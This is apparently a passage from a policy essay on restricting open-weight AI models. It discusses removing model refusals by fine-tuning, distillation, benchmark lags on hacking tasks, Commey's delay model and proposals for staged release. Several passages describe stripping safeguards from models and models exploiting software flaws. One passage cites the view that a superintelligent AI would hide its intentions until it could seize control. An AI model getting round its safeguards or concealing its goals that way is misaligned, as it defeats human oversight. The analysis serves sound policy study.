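The owner of a model with private weights can still retune it at any time, and could even build in a hidden loyalty. OpenAI used a version of o3 without the usual refusals for some comparisons with gpt-oss, and it had reduced its models' safeguards before they attacked Hugging Face. Some companies also let customers fine-tune hosted models, which Tse and colleagues note can override the safeguards. Restricting open release would leave only the owners and a limited number of customers able to retune the strongest models.

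Owners can also correct their mistakes. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss, which Casper and colleagues report has more than 3 million downloads a month. But users had no say in receiving the faulty GPT-4o update, whereas someone who runs an open model can keep the old version.

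Defenders have good reasons to retune models too. A hospital may want one that understands its records, and speakers of a less common language may need one that a large company would not bother to build. A security team may have to remove refusals before a model will examine real attack code. Hosted models refused to do this for Hugging Face after the July break-in. A safeguard that blocked all retraining would remove much of the value of open weights.

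Data filtering is better in this respect. When O'Brien and colleagues retrained their filtered models on ordinary encyclopedia text, the models gained no knowledge of dangerous biology, whereas a defence added after the main training quickly stopped working. Users could therefore make most legitimate changes to a filtered model while it still lacked some dangerous knowledge. But they could also remove its refusals or change its goals.

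### A model for an army

Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse to help with war crimes, such as a deliberate attack on a hospital, and then publishes the weights. If an army downloads the model to help plan its operations, its engineers can probably remove the refusals without weakening the model much. The developer might never find out, and every copy the army makes of the modified model will also lack the refusals.

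Filtering the training data would not prevent this, because a model has to recognise a hospital to spare it, and the same knowledge would help it attack one. A licence that prohibits military use might not help either, if the allegations about Chinese military use of Meta's models are true. The army could also train the model on its own maps, reports and procedures. The gpt-oss test suggests that such training might make the model more familiar with the army's work without making it much better at planning in general.

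The engineers might remove the refusals for a lawful reason. A cautious model may refuse to discuss any target, including an enemy tank, so an army defending its country cannot rely on it. Once the refusals are gone, however, only the army's own rules and personnel can stop an unlawful order. If the model replaces officers who might have refused that order, the army loses one of its internal checks. A rival army that learns the refusals were removed may remove them from its own models for fear of falling behind.

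If the model were hosted, its developer could set conditions and withdraw the service when the army broke them. But a powerful government could pressure the developer, as the Pentagon did in its dispute with Anthropic, pay for a version without the refusals, or train its own model. A restriction would therefore do little to stop a great power determined to use AI for war crimes, though it could hinder a militia or a small dictatorship.

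## Whom a restriction delays, and for how long

A militia that can't download a strong model may find another way to get one. The argument's fourth premise is that keeping models closed would deny dangerous actors the capability for long enough to matter. In 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best hosted ones by roughly three to eight months, depending on the test. That lag came from individual companies keeping their models closed, not from a rule against publication, and it shows how long it takes another company to publish something similar. A rule that bound every developer could delay people with few resources for much longer, but it would delay a powerful state less.

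### How far open models trail hosted ones

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that the best open models lagged the best hosted models by an average of four months between January and late May 2026. It scores each model on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. For each day in the period, it took the highest-scoring open model then available and found the most recent date on which the best hosted model was not significantly better. The lag for that day is the time between the two dates.

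This method favors open models. Because test scores are uncertain, Epoch AI repeatedly resampled them and recalculated the index. It counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the hosted one in at least 5% of the recalculations. If Epoch AI had required the open model to have the higher estimated score, the average lag would have been six months. The average gap in scores was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

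Epoch AI gives two other reasons why the true gap may be larger. Open models tend to do worse than hosted ones on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to public tests. Companies with hosted models sometimes don't release their strongest models, so the index leaves those out.

The measured lag of GLM-5.2, an open model that Z.ai published in June, varies with the choice of tests. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used an index from the company Artificial Analysis and found that GLM-5.2 matched a hosted model released 3.4 months earlier. CAISI (2026), the American government's AI testing institute, used its own evaluations and judged GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2, which was six months old. In April, CAISI had estimated that another Chinese open model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was about eight months behind.

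The difference may matter less for everyday work than it appears from these figures. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and other multi-step tasks that made Anthropic's hosted models a commercial success.

### The lag in hacking

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the British institute AISI compares models on hacking alone and reports that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed like leading hosted models released four to seven months earlier. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from beginner to expert level. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

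The gap was larger on longer attacks. On "The Last Ones", the 32-step attack on a simulated company network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a seven-month-old model that was not among the leading models at hacking. AISI treats these results as weaker evidence because it has few such networks. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan.

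Open models can partly offset their weakness with lower prices. At advertised prices, one long attempt on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could therefore make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5, though this helps only if the cheaper model sometimes succeeds.

Kimi K3 came out in July and did better than GLM-5.2. UK AISI and CAISI tested it on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can turn 41 real flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32%, GLM-5.2 scored 24%, and the leading American models averaged about 76%, according to The Decoder. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any code on the target, while the best hosted models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. On "The Last Ones",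 Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models.

Kimi K3's lag depends on the measure. Its average of 17 steps is close to the 16 that Opus 4.6, a model five months older, completed in AISI's earlier test. But in one of its ten attempts, Kimi K3 took over the whole network, about three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. An attacker who can make many attempts may care more about that single success than about the average.

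The comparison also leaves out an advantage that Kimi K3 has for attackers. The two institutes switched off the American models' safeguards, which members of the public cannot do. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, so some attackers may get more help from it than from a stronger model that refuses their requests.

The newest estimate, from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* in October 2026, puts GLM-5.3, the best open model on its index of hacking ability, level with the best hosted models of six to seven months earlier. Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 in August, only two months after GLM-5.2. The model card, *GLM-5.3*, states that the two share a base model and that further training more than doubled the scores on tests of exploiting flaws. This result suggests that further training can sometimes add a great deal of hacking skill, although OpenAI gained little when it trained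 gpt-oss on hacking exercises.

The lag can therefore change quickly. It grows when a hosted model advances suddenly and shrinks when an open developer trains hard for a particular skill. AISI warns that its figures do not predict whether open models will match the large advances in hacking that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

### Other routes to the same capability

Suppose an American company keeps a model closed and a Chinese company publishes an equally capable one six months later. The American company's decision has delayed public access to a model that capable by six months. An American law requiring the company to keep its model closed would not lengthen the delay. A rule that also bound the Chinese company would prevent the later release, and the delay would then depend on how else people could get such a model.

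A state or a large company can train its own powerful model. This is expensive, but followers may spend much less than leaders. On Epoch AI's index, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored within two points of GPT-5 less than six months after GPT-5 came out. Moonshot appears to have used about a tenth as much computing power to train it, though the estimate for GPT-5 is speculative.

A state may also steal the weights. Hendrycks and colleagues thought it unrealistic to secure weights against another superpower, but probably nobody outside the companies and intelligence agencies knows how often such thefts succeed. People who can't steal a model can buy access to a hosted one through a reseller, as the virologists in Anthropic's case did. Resold access is less useful than a copy of the weights, because the developer's filters still apply and the developer can close the account.

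Another possibility is distillation from a hosted model's answers. Axios's *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at Graphistry, which had tested GLM-5.2 on security investigations, suggested the model might be an "illegal distillation of both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8". Z.ai did not respond to Axios's request for comment.

Whether Moonshot distilled an American model is similarly disputed. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models by so much in hacking. This is plausible, because hosted models refuse many requests for help with attacks, so a company that copied their answers would collect few good examples. But Moonshot may instead have lacked suitable data or chosen not to train Kimi K3 for hacking. The host company's records of who sent questions to its model, and how many, would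 be much better evidence than a test score, which cannot show where training data came from.

If open developers depend on distillation, hosted companies could lengthen the lag by detecting it or by offering their best models to fewer customers, but a ban on publishing weights would not stop distillation. Developers that can do without distillation would keep catching up even if hosted companies blocked every attempt at it. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai let GLM-5.3 practise hacking in controlled environments, which is some evidence that open developers can at least partly do without distillation.

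### Commey's model of delay

A restriction could backfire if it delayed defenders more than attackers. Commey (2026) examines this possibility with a mathematical model in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*. The model includes sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals; defenders, such as the many people who maintain software; and opportunists, who would misuse a capable AI model if it were easy to get but would not go to much trouble for it. Commey used AI tools to help develop the paper and its code.

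In Commey's model, adversaries under a restriction find an adequate substitute at a constant rate of λS a year, and defenders at a rate of λD. The chance that a group still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt), and its average wait is 1/λ years. The baseline rates are 0.95 for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which give average waits of about 13 and 17 months. Because the waits are random, a defender would still find a substitute before an adversary in about 42% of cases.

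If a group can get a model by several routes, the yearly rates at which those routes succeed add up. Suppose a criminal gang would wait two years on average to steal a model, four years to distil one and four years to buy one from an insider. The rates are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 a year, so the gang waits one year on average for the first route to succeed. Blocking theft would double the average wait to two years, while blocking distillation would lengthen it by only four months.

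Commey then works out how long each group has the capability, giving less weight to later years through a discount rate, ρ. Someone who gets a substitute at time T keeps it from then on, which is worth e^(−ρT)/ρ discounted years. Averaged over every possible value of T, this comes to:

A = λ / [ρ(λ + ρ)]

The fraction λ/(λ + ρ) equals 1 − ρ/(λ + ρ), so it rises with λ. A restriction therefore gives adversaries more discounted time with the capability than defenders exactly when λS is greater than λD. With Commey's discount rate of 0.35 a year, adversaries have the capability for 2.09 discounted years and defenders for 1.90. Both would have it for 2.86 if the developer published the weights at once, so defenders lose more time to the restriction than adversaries do.

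A release adds less to a group's capability when more of its members would have had a substitute anyway. If access is worth q to a group, publishing the weights raises its expected capability at time t by q × e^(−λt). The table uses Commey's baseline rates and sets q to 1 for every group, which assumes that the model is equally useful to all of them.

| Time since release | Added for sophisticated adversaries | Added for defenders | Added for opportunists without substitutes |
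|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.62 | 0.70 | nearly 1 |
| 1 year | 0.39 | 0.50 | nearly 1 |
| 2 years | 0.15 | 0.25 | nearly 1 |

Release adds more for defenders than for sophisticated adversaries because fewer defenders would have found a substitute. This result depends on how useful the model is to each side. In Commey's baseline, the model is slightly more useful to adversaries (q = 1.10) than to defenders (q = 0.95). With those values, release adds more for adversaries during the first seven months and more for defenders after that. If the model were five times as useful to adversaries as to defenders, release could add more for adversaries even after a year in which they found substitutes four times as fast as defenders did.

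### Opportunists and foreign releases

Opportunists gain most from a release in this model, and even a little harm from them per unit of capability can make release worse than restriction. Suppose each unit lets defenders prevent as much harm as it lets sophisticated adversaries cause. After a year, release is better by 0.50 − 0.39 = 0.11. Opportunists would cancel this benefit if they did only about a ninth as much harm per unit as the sophisticated adversaries, even before counting the lasting harm from weights that nobody can recall.

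This supports the case for a restriction, because the argument's first premise is about the many small groups and individuals whom nobody can deter, and a restriction would delay them longest.

But opportunists lack substitutes only while nobody else publishes a comparable model. If a company in another country publishes one after six months, opportunists can download that model immediately. Commey's model does not cover this case well, because it assumes that each group finds its substitute independently. Attackers and defenders would get the foreign model at the same time, so its release would not by itself give attackers an advantage. Attackers would gain an advantage if the law barred defenders from using foreign models, since criminals would ignore the ban.

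Not everyone can use published weights immediately. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 eleven days after it began offering the hosted model, but it recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run it. Someone with an ordinary computer must rent hardware or wait for a smaller model of similar ability. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards matched the best AI systems within a year. The number of opportunists with the capability would therefore keep growing for some time after a release, and defenders could use that time to prepare.

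Commey also calculates how quickly adversaries must find substitutes for release to become better than control. In a simplified version of the model, release may be worse if adversaries would never find a substitute, because it gives them a capability they could not otherwise have. Let θ be the size of that disadvantage, as a share of all the harm adversaries would do if they had the capability from the start. Release becomes better once λS, the rate at which adversaries find substitutes, exceeds ρθ/(1 − θ). If θ is 0.7 and ρ is 0.35, for instance, the threshold is about 0.82 a year, or an average wait of 15 months.

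The threshold exists only if θ is between 0 and 1. If opportunists would do enough damage, or if permanently losing control over the weights would be harmful enough, θ is above 1 and control is better however quickly sophisticated adversaries find substitutes. The fact that an adversary has an equivalent model is therefore not a sufficient reason to publish one, because control still has the benefit of keeping the capability from everyone else.

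### A head start for defenders

Developers can also delay publication while selected defenders use the model. Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Axios reports that the company held back the weights for two weeks, tested the model's safety controls and gave selected security partners access because it considered the model so good at finding and exploiting flaws. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI, warned three days after the announcement that open models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI sells hosted models that compete with Z.ai's.

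Commey gives a formula for the chance that a defender-first window works. Suppose defenders turn access into working protection at a rate of μ a year, and the window lasts τ years. The window succeeds if defenders finish before it closes and before an adversary finds a substitute. The chance density of finishing at time t is μe^(−μt), and the chance that the adversary still has no substitute at that time is e^(−λS × t). Multiplying the two and adding up the results over the whole window gives:

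P = μ/(μ + λS) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λS)τ))

If defenders need six months on average, μ is 2 per year. With Commey's baseline rate for adversaries, a six-month window then has about a 52% chance of working. Even a window with no end would have only a 68% chance, because an adversary would sometimes find a substitute first.

| Average time defenders need | Two-week window | Six-month window | Two-year window |
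|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 62% | 96% | 96% |
| 6 months | 7% | 52% | 68% |
| 4 years | 1% | 9% | 19% |

A two-week window is therefore useful mainly to defenders who can act within weeks. Extending the window helps slower defenders, but after a while the main danger is that an adversary gets the capability another way. If, on average, adversaries found a substitute in three months and defenders needed two years, a one-year window would work only about 11% of the time.

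The formula describes a single typical defender. If Z.ai's partners protected only themselves, everyone outside the programme would be as exposed on the day of publication as they would have been without the delay. The delay helps most when the partners maintain software that many other people use.

Their repairs can create a new risk, however. When programmers publish a fix in open source code, attackers can study the change to find the flaw. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes. This cost roughly $1,000 per release, and the attacks would have needed only one click from the victim. Defenders with early access to a new model therefore need to deliver repairs soon after publishing them, or attackers with an older model may exploit the same flaws first.

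A government could make such a window compulsory. Under one proposal, if open models threatened to catch up with hosted ones, the open models' developers would have to give defenders access for a fixed period before publishing the weights. Defenders could use the model on the developer's servers during that period. This resembles the usual way of disclosing software flaws. Fixing the length would stop officials or competitors from postponing publication indefinitely with new demands.

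A fixed delay ends whether or not anyone is safer. Commey would instead tie publication to milestones, such as tested patches and support for organisations that could not install them alone. Milestones measure protection better, but they could let the slowest organisations hold up a release for years. A rule could set both milestones and a final date, so that developers could publish early if defenders were ready and would not have to wait indefinitely.

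### Comparing four policies

Commey used a computer simulation to score four policies on their benefits minus their harms: controlled access, early access for defenders followed by open release, immediate open release with safeguards, and immediate open release with minimal safeguards. He assumes that sophisticated adversaries can remove the safeguards from open weights, but that safeguards still deter 62% of opportunistic misuse and make the model 13% less useful to defenders.

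He first used his baseline values, then tried 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs, including how fast each side finds substitutes and how much harm opportunists do. He later repeated this with narrower and wider ranges for each input.

| Policy | Baseline score | Share of combinations in which it came first | Share with wider ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | −1.46 | 18% | 32% |
| Defender-first window | −1.07 | 31% | 24% |
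| Open weights with safeguards | −1.11 | 44% | 33% |
| Open weights with minimal safeguards | −1.96 | 7% | 11% |

At the baseline, the window did slightly better than immediate release with safeguards. Its best length was 1.72 years, but Commey had capped it at two years and warns against treating the figure as a recommendation. He also stresses that the shares are not probabilities and depend heavily on the ranges he chose. Controlled access came first in only 8% of combinations with the narrower ranges, and in four times as many with the wider ones.

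The amount of opportunistic misuse affected the ranking more than the speed at which adversaries found substitutes. Controlled access ranked first in 2.5% of combinations when misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38.2% when it was in the highest. Faster substitution by adversaries roughly halved the share of combinations in which it ranked first, from 25.3% to 12.9%. People who debate mainly whether China already has an equivalent model may therefore overlook the more important question of how much damage less capable people would do with such a model.

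### What the model leaves out

The constant rates are unrealistic. They make an adversary as likely to get a substitute in the first week as in any later week, although training a model takes months. They therefore understate how much a short restriction protects against adversaries who must train their own model. In later years the real rate might rise as computing power becomes cheaper, or jump on the day a foreign company publishes a new model.

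Commey also assumes that an attacker either has an adequate substitute for a restricted model or has none. But a substitute can be partly adequate. Kimi K3 completed about half of a simulated attack on average, and all of it in one of ten attempts. Commey acknowledges that one model might replace another for finding flaws but not for breaking into a network without human help. If an adversary already has a weaker model, restricting a stronger one denies them only the additional capability.

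Most of the numbers are invented, and Commey calls them illustrative. Commey also lists what nobody has yet measured, including how long sophisticated attackers and ordinary defenders need to get a substitute. The lags that Epoch AI and AISI estimated don't fill this gap, because they measure how long it took someone to publish a model of a given ability, not how long it took a particular gang or hospital to be able to use one. A spy agency may have stolen the restricted model months before a similar one was published, and a small hospital may never manage to run the published one.

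Some of the assumptions favour open release. At the baseline, Commey gives open weights with safeguards more than four times the general benefits of controlled access, for reasons such as privacy and competition. He varied the size of this advantage but never reversed it, and he calls the order of benefits his most consequential structural assumption. He kept the discount rate fixed at 0.35, which makes a harm ten years away count for 3% as much as the same harm today. A separate penalty for weights that nobody can recall after release partly offsets this, but its size is another assumption.

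The baseline suits hacking better than biology. It assumes that each additional defender with access adds protection, as when thousands of programmers repair their own software. This is less true of protection against a pathogen. When this kind of shared defence was in the lowest quarter of its range, open weights with safeguards ranked first in only 27% of combinations, compared with 60% in the highest quarter. Biology also carries a small chance of an enormous loss, and Commey lets users of his model decide how much weight to give it.

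## Measures short of withholding the weights

A stable balance of power requires withholding weights only if no weaker measure would preserve it. One such measure is a defender-first window, which gives defenders access to a model before its open release. Developers and governments could also judge each release by the risk it adds, limit access to approved users, publish older models on a schedule, strengthen defences while open models lag behind closed ones, or wait for a first serious harm before acting. In computer security, some of these might be enough, because defenders can fix many of the vulnerabilities a new model exposes. In biology, where defences take years to build, the measures most likely to work would themselves keep dangerous weights private.

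### The marginal-risk test

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argued that people who assess the dangers of open models should measure marginal risk. A language model may give accurate information about a dangerous pathogen, for example, but this adds little risk if the same information is easy to find online. They set out six steps for an assessment:

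1. Identify the attackers and how they would misuse the model.
2. Establish how much of the risk exists without open models.
3. Examine the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily defenders could respond.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

A check of seven earlier studies against these steps found six incomplete. None of the six could show on its own that open models had increased the danger, though their conclusions could still be correct.

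Kapoor and colleagues then tried the method on two kinds of misuse. They judged the marginal risk to be considerable for sexual images made without consent and low for automated searches for software flaws. People could cheaply fine-tune an open model to depict a particular person. For software flaws, they knew of no evidence at the time that criminals had successfully used open models this way, and they assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. GLM-5.3 can now turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks, so their judgement about software flaws needs reassessing.

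The method is useful because it requires critics and supporters of open models to say what they are comparing. But Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that it is not a complete rule for deciding whether to release a model. It has no way of weighing benefits against risks and cannot cover dangers nobody has thought of.

### Thresholds for open weights

The framework that Tse and colleagues published in November 2026 makes marginal risk part of a release procedure. A developer considers where people will use the model, who might misuse it and what it can do, then compares the resulting danger with society's ability to withstand harm. The same model might be safe to publish only once DNA suppliers screen their orders well. The developer can openly release the weights of models in the green zone, must restrict or stage the release of those in the yellow zone, and suspends the release of those in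 the red zone.

An ability that is acceptable in a hosted model may be too dangerous to release in an open one. The developer of a hosted model can count its filters and monitoring as protection, but the developer of an open model has to consider what a well-resourced attacker could make the model do by fine-tuning it.

Tse and colleagues recommend combining these considerations through "holistic judgment" and offer no formula. This gives a company that wants to publish plenty of room to decide in its own favour. The problem is common across the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored every company below 25% for defining acceptable risk in terms that outsiders could check.

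The framework also ties the depth of testing to how the open model compares with the best hosted ones. A model that surpasses them needs the most intensive tests and an outside audit, while one well below them needs only a simplified evaluation. This saves effort but can understate the danger. Hosted models have safeguards, so an open model far behind them may still be the strongest one that an attacker can use without being watched. As hosted models improve, the framework also requires less testing for an open model of any given ability, even though that model is no less dangerous.

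### Specifying the attacker

Whether a model is too dangerous also depends on who uses it. James Zhang's *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, lists six attacker attributes that evaluators should specify before they test a model: technical sophistication, subject knowledge, organisational capacity, infrastructure, money and time. Medical researchers similarly register their plans before a trial so they cannot choose a more convenient analysis afterwards.

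The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues has results for beginners, but these are little help in predicting how much a model would help a trained biologist who has two years but must find a laboratory. A developer that considered only beginners might publish a model that would substantially help the biologist. Zhang's profiles would make that gap visible, but he leaves open how much risk is acceptable.

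Even with better profiles, testing would still have a more basic limit. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Evaluators who fail to find a dangerous ability may not have looked hard enough, and an attacker may later find a better way to elicit it.

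Even occasional mistakes add up with open weights, because nobody can undo a release. Suppose evaluators miss one dangerous model in five, and their mistakes are independent. If developers submit ten dangerous models for open release, the chance that at least one gets through is 89%. To keep that chance below 10%, evaluators could miss only about one in a hundred.

### How small steps add up

Marginal risk depends on a baseline, and developers do not agree on one. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists several, including human performance, the technology of an earlier year, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model. It found that at least six large companies had safety policies that referred, explicitly or implicitly, to competitors' models. Under such a policy, a company may relax its safeguards if a rival has released a similar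 model with weaker ones.

For open weights, this reasoning is sound only when people can already download a model with the same abilities, so that publishing another gives attackers little that is new. *Marginal Risk is BS*, a forum post, rejects even this, comparing it to a careless virus laboratory that excuses itself because other laboratories are careless too. The comparison is weak because each additional laboratory creates a separate chance of an accident, whereas a second model with the same abilities mostly gives attackers abilities they already have. However, Williams and colleagues note that attackers could combine two models with slightly different strengths to do more harm than they could with either alone.

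The larger problem is that each release raises the baseline for the next. Suppose existing open models create a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe each year, and a rule permits any release that raises the current chance by no more than a tenth. If every release adds the full tenth, the chance is 0.26% after 10 releases, about 1.1% after 25 and nearly 12% after 50, although each one complied with the rule. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes the same danger, in which each model can look only slightly worse than the last while the total risk becomes unacceptable.

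A fixed baseline would prevent this. If the rule in the example compared every model with the original 0.1% and allowed the risk to double at most, it would block the eighth release. But if a company outside the rule had already published an equally dangerous model, blocking the eighth would achieve little. A fixed baseline therefore protects people only if it binds nearly everyone able to publish such models. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that without a common rule, each company may behave recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to do so.

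Özcan and colleagues point out that in 2025, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 4 as potentially a high risk for help with weapons of mass destruction, while DeepSeek published an updated R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks did not measure the danger that concerned Anthropic, so R1 may not have been equally dangerous. But another developer could have used R1 as its baseline without establishing whether it was.

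Tse and colleagues recognise that small increases can compound, and recommend that developers periodically review the cumulative trend. A review could lead developers to stop publishing in time, but that would mean withholding the next set of weights.

### Access for approved users

Developers could instead give a capable model only to vetted researchers and defenders. According to the July 2026 industry letter (Microsoft, 2026), defenders need models with capabilities comparable to those of the advanced AI that attackers use. This is a good argument for giving defenders access, but developers could often provide it through their own servers.

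Some work, such as research on how a model represents information internally, requires the weights themselves. A developer could let approved users download them, but each download adds another place they can leak from. Kapoor and colleagues cite Meta's first LLaMA model as evidence that such limits are hard to enforce. Meta offered the weights to approved researchers in early 2023, and within weeks people were sharing them publicly.

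The weights are more likely to leak as more users are approved to hold a copy. If each organisation with a copy has a 1% chance of leaking it in a year, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 18% with 20 organisations and 99% with 500. A programme large enough to help most defenders would therefore be unlikely to keep the weights private for long. Access through the developer's servers avoids this problem, because the developer can approve thousands of users without giving any of them a copy.

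Controlled access could spread the benefits of a dangerous model more widely, but it does not remove the need for a restriction. A rule that allows approved users in but forbids general release is still a restriction, and without such a rule, controlled access lasts only until some developer chooses to publish the weights.

A staged release starts with controlled access and may end with open weights. According to SmarterX, the American company Thinking Machines Lab proposes to move from monitored access on its own servers to full release, widening access only when the evidence supports it. This gives a developer time to discover misuse before making an irreversible decision. However, users may behave better when monitored than they would with a private copy, and safeguards that worked on the server may not survive publication. Good behaviour during the early stages is therefore only weak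 evidence that full release is safe.

### Releasing older models on a schedule

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a trade between American AI companies and the government. The leading companies want protection from antitrust law so they can cooperate against threats such as theft and distillation. In return, they would publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once those models had passed independent risk evaluations. They now rarely publish even their older models, partly because they fear distillation.

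The proposal is mainly about competition with China. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5% for American ones. But a release schedule could also help security. Defenders would know when a new ability was about to become public, and honest users could choose an American model with better protection against hijacking. In a 2025 evaluation by CAISI, attackers were on average 12 times as likely to hijack agents built on DeepSeek's models as agents built on leading American ones. Criminals, however, could still remove the American model's refusals.

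The schedule would have to release American models early enough to win users from Chinese competitors, but late enough for defenders to replace vulnerable systems. To win those users, the American models must be at least as good as the Chinese ones. The best open Chinese models trail hosted ones by four to seven months in hacking, so an American flagship published a year after its debut would probably already be behind them. But hospitals and industrial operators may need years to replace their vulnerable systems. The Manhattan Institute accepts that the range of models both strong enough and safe enough may be narrow.

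A model that could help someone make a pathogen when it was new can still do so two years later, so publishing it becomes safe only if defences have improved enough in the meantime. The independent evaluation therefore protects people more than the schedule does. If evaluators reject a model, the companies have to postpone its release, perhaps indefinitely.

### Adapting while the lag lasts

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued for making the most of "adaptation buffers". The Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner*, which accompanies an interview with her, describes a buffer as the time between the first demonstration of a capability and its wide availability. Society could use that time to patch software, screen DNA orders, stockpile masks and prepare in other ways. She considers this more realistic and less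 authoritarian than trying to keep dangerous AI capabilities from spreading to terrorists and other malicious groups.

Unlike trying to stop a capability from spreading, adaptation also protects against stolen, distilled and secretly trained models. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* points out that even nuclear non-proliferation has required inspections, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. Non-proliferation was at least partly enforceable because nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck. Model weights are much easier to copy and hide.

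Adaptation would make a restriction unnecessary, though, only if it kept pace with every new generation of models. Suppose defenders need a year to prepare for a given level of hacking ability, but models with that ability can be downloaded after six months. At release, defenders would be ready only for models six months older. AISI estimated in February that the length of hacking tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, the new model could complete tasks about 2.4 times as long as the ones defenders had prepared for. The next generation would bring the same shortfall unless defenders became faster or had more time before release.

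The shortfall would be larger in biology. In his post for Anthropic, Amodei calls defence against pandemic-level viruses "a multi-year operational task in the best case", and cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to produce Covid-19 vaccines. If the task took three years and the buffer lasted six months, people would be exposed for two and a half years. General measures such as cleaner indoor air would shorten this period if they were already in place.

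The buffer also depends on the companies with the strongest models withholding the weights. If one of them published its best model as soon as it was ready, defenders' only time to prepare would be the time since its abilities first became known, which might be none. Toner's approach is therefore a strong alternative to a permanent restriction, but it may need a temporary restriction, or companies that remain cautious about releasing their best models.

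### Waiting for a first harm

In an August 2026 post for Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues for waiting because people resist even small sacrifices to prevent a disaster but demand strong action as soon as one begins. He sees this pattern in the responses to the attacks of 11 September 2001, Covid-19 and the Hugging Face break-in. He thinks campaigning for early action uses up political support, so he would reserve it for dangers that would leave no time to react. He counts a superintelligent AI that tried to seize control among these dangers, because it would hide its intentions until it expected to win.

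He thinks criminal use of open weights is different. Hackers might do billions of dollars of damage, but that would be enough to make the government act. He expects biological attacks to give a warning too. Before AI makes an attacker a thousand times more effective, it will make one twice as effective, and an anthrax campaign that would have killed one person might kill two. He expects governments to panic then and ban open models. He believes a fight with supporters of open weights would fail now anyway, because they are numerous and confident. He also thinks the benefits of open models entitle their supporters to a chance to show that defence can work.

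Alexander thinks the strongest counterargument is that a small attack might not come first. The faster progress is, the more serious this objection becomes. Going from twice to a thousand times as effective takes about nine doublings. Suppose bioterrorists attempt an attack once every five years on average. If effectiveness doubles every six months, the nine doublings take four and a half years, and the chance of at least one attempt in that time is 59%. If it doubles every two months, they take a year and a half, and the chance falls to 26%.

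Alexander replies that AI would probably make attacks more frequent as well as more deadly, and that hacking alone would alarm people enough. Both claims are plausible, but a government would also have to learn that an open model had contributed to an attack. Reports of the AI-assisted attacks on Britain and Canada in late 2026 did not identify the models, and a government that cannot tell whether criminals used open weights has less reason to ban them. A wave of hacking might also lead to computer security rules that do not restrict biology models.

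Even an attack that gave clear warning of the danger would come after stronger models had been released. Suppose attackers start work with a model that makes them twice as effective and need a year to prepare. If the effectiveness that open models provide doubles every six months, people can download a model that makes attackers eight times as effective by the time the attack takes place. If the government then needs six months to pass a ban, the multiple rises to 16. The ban would stop further increases, but anyone who wanted the strongest model could already have downloaded it.

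This may be tolerable for hacking, because defenders can patch the flaws those models find. But it is a serious risk in biology, and Özcan and colleagues warn that waiting for clear evidence of harm could be a damaging mistake. Alexander expects an eventual ban, so his disagreement is more about when a restriction should begin than whether the world will need one.

### Testing every capable model

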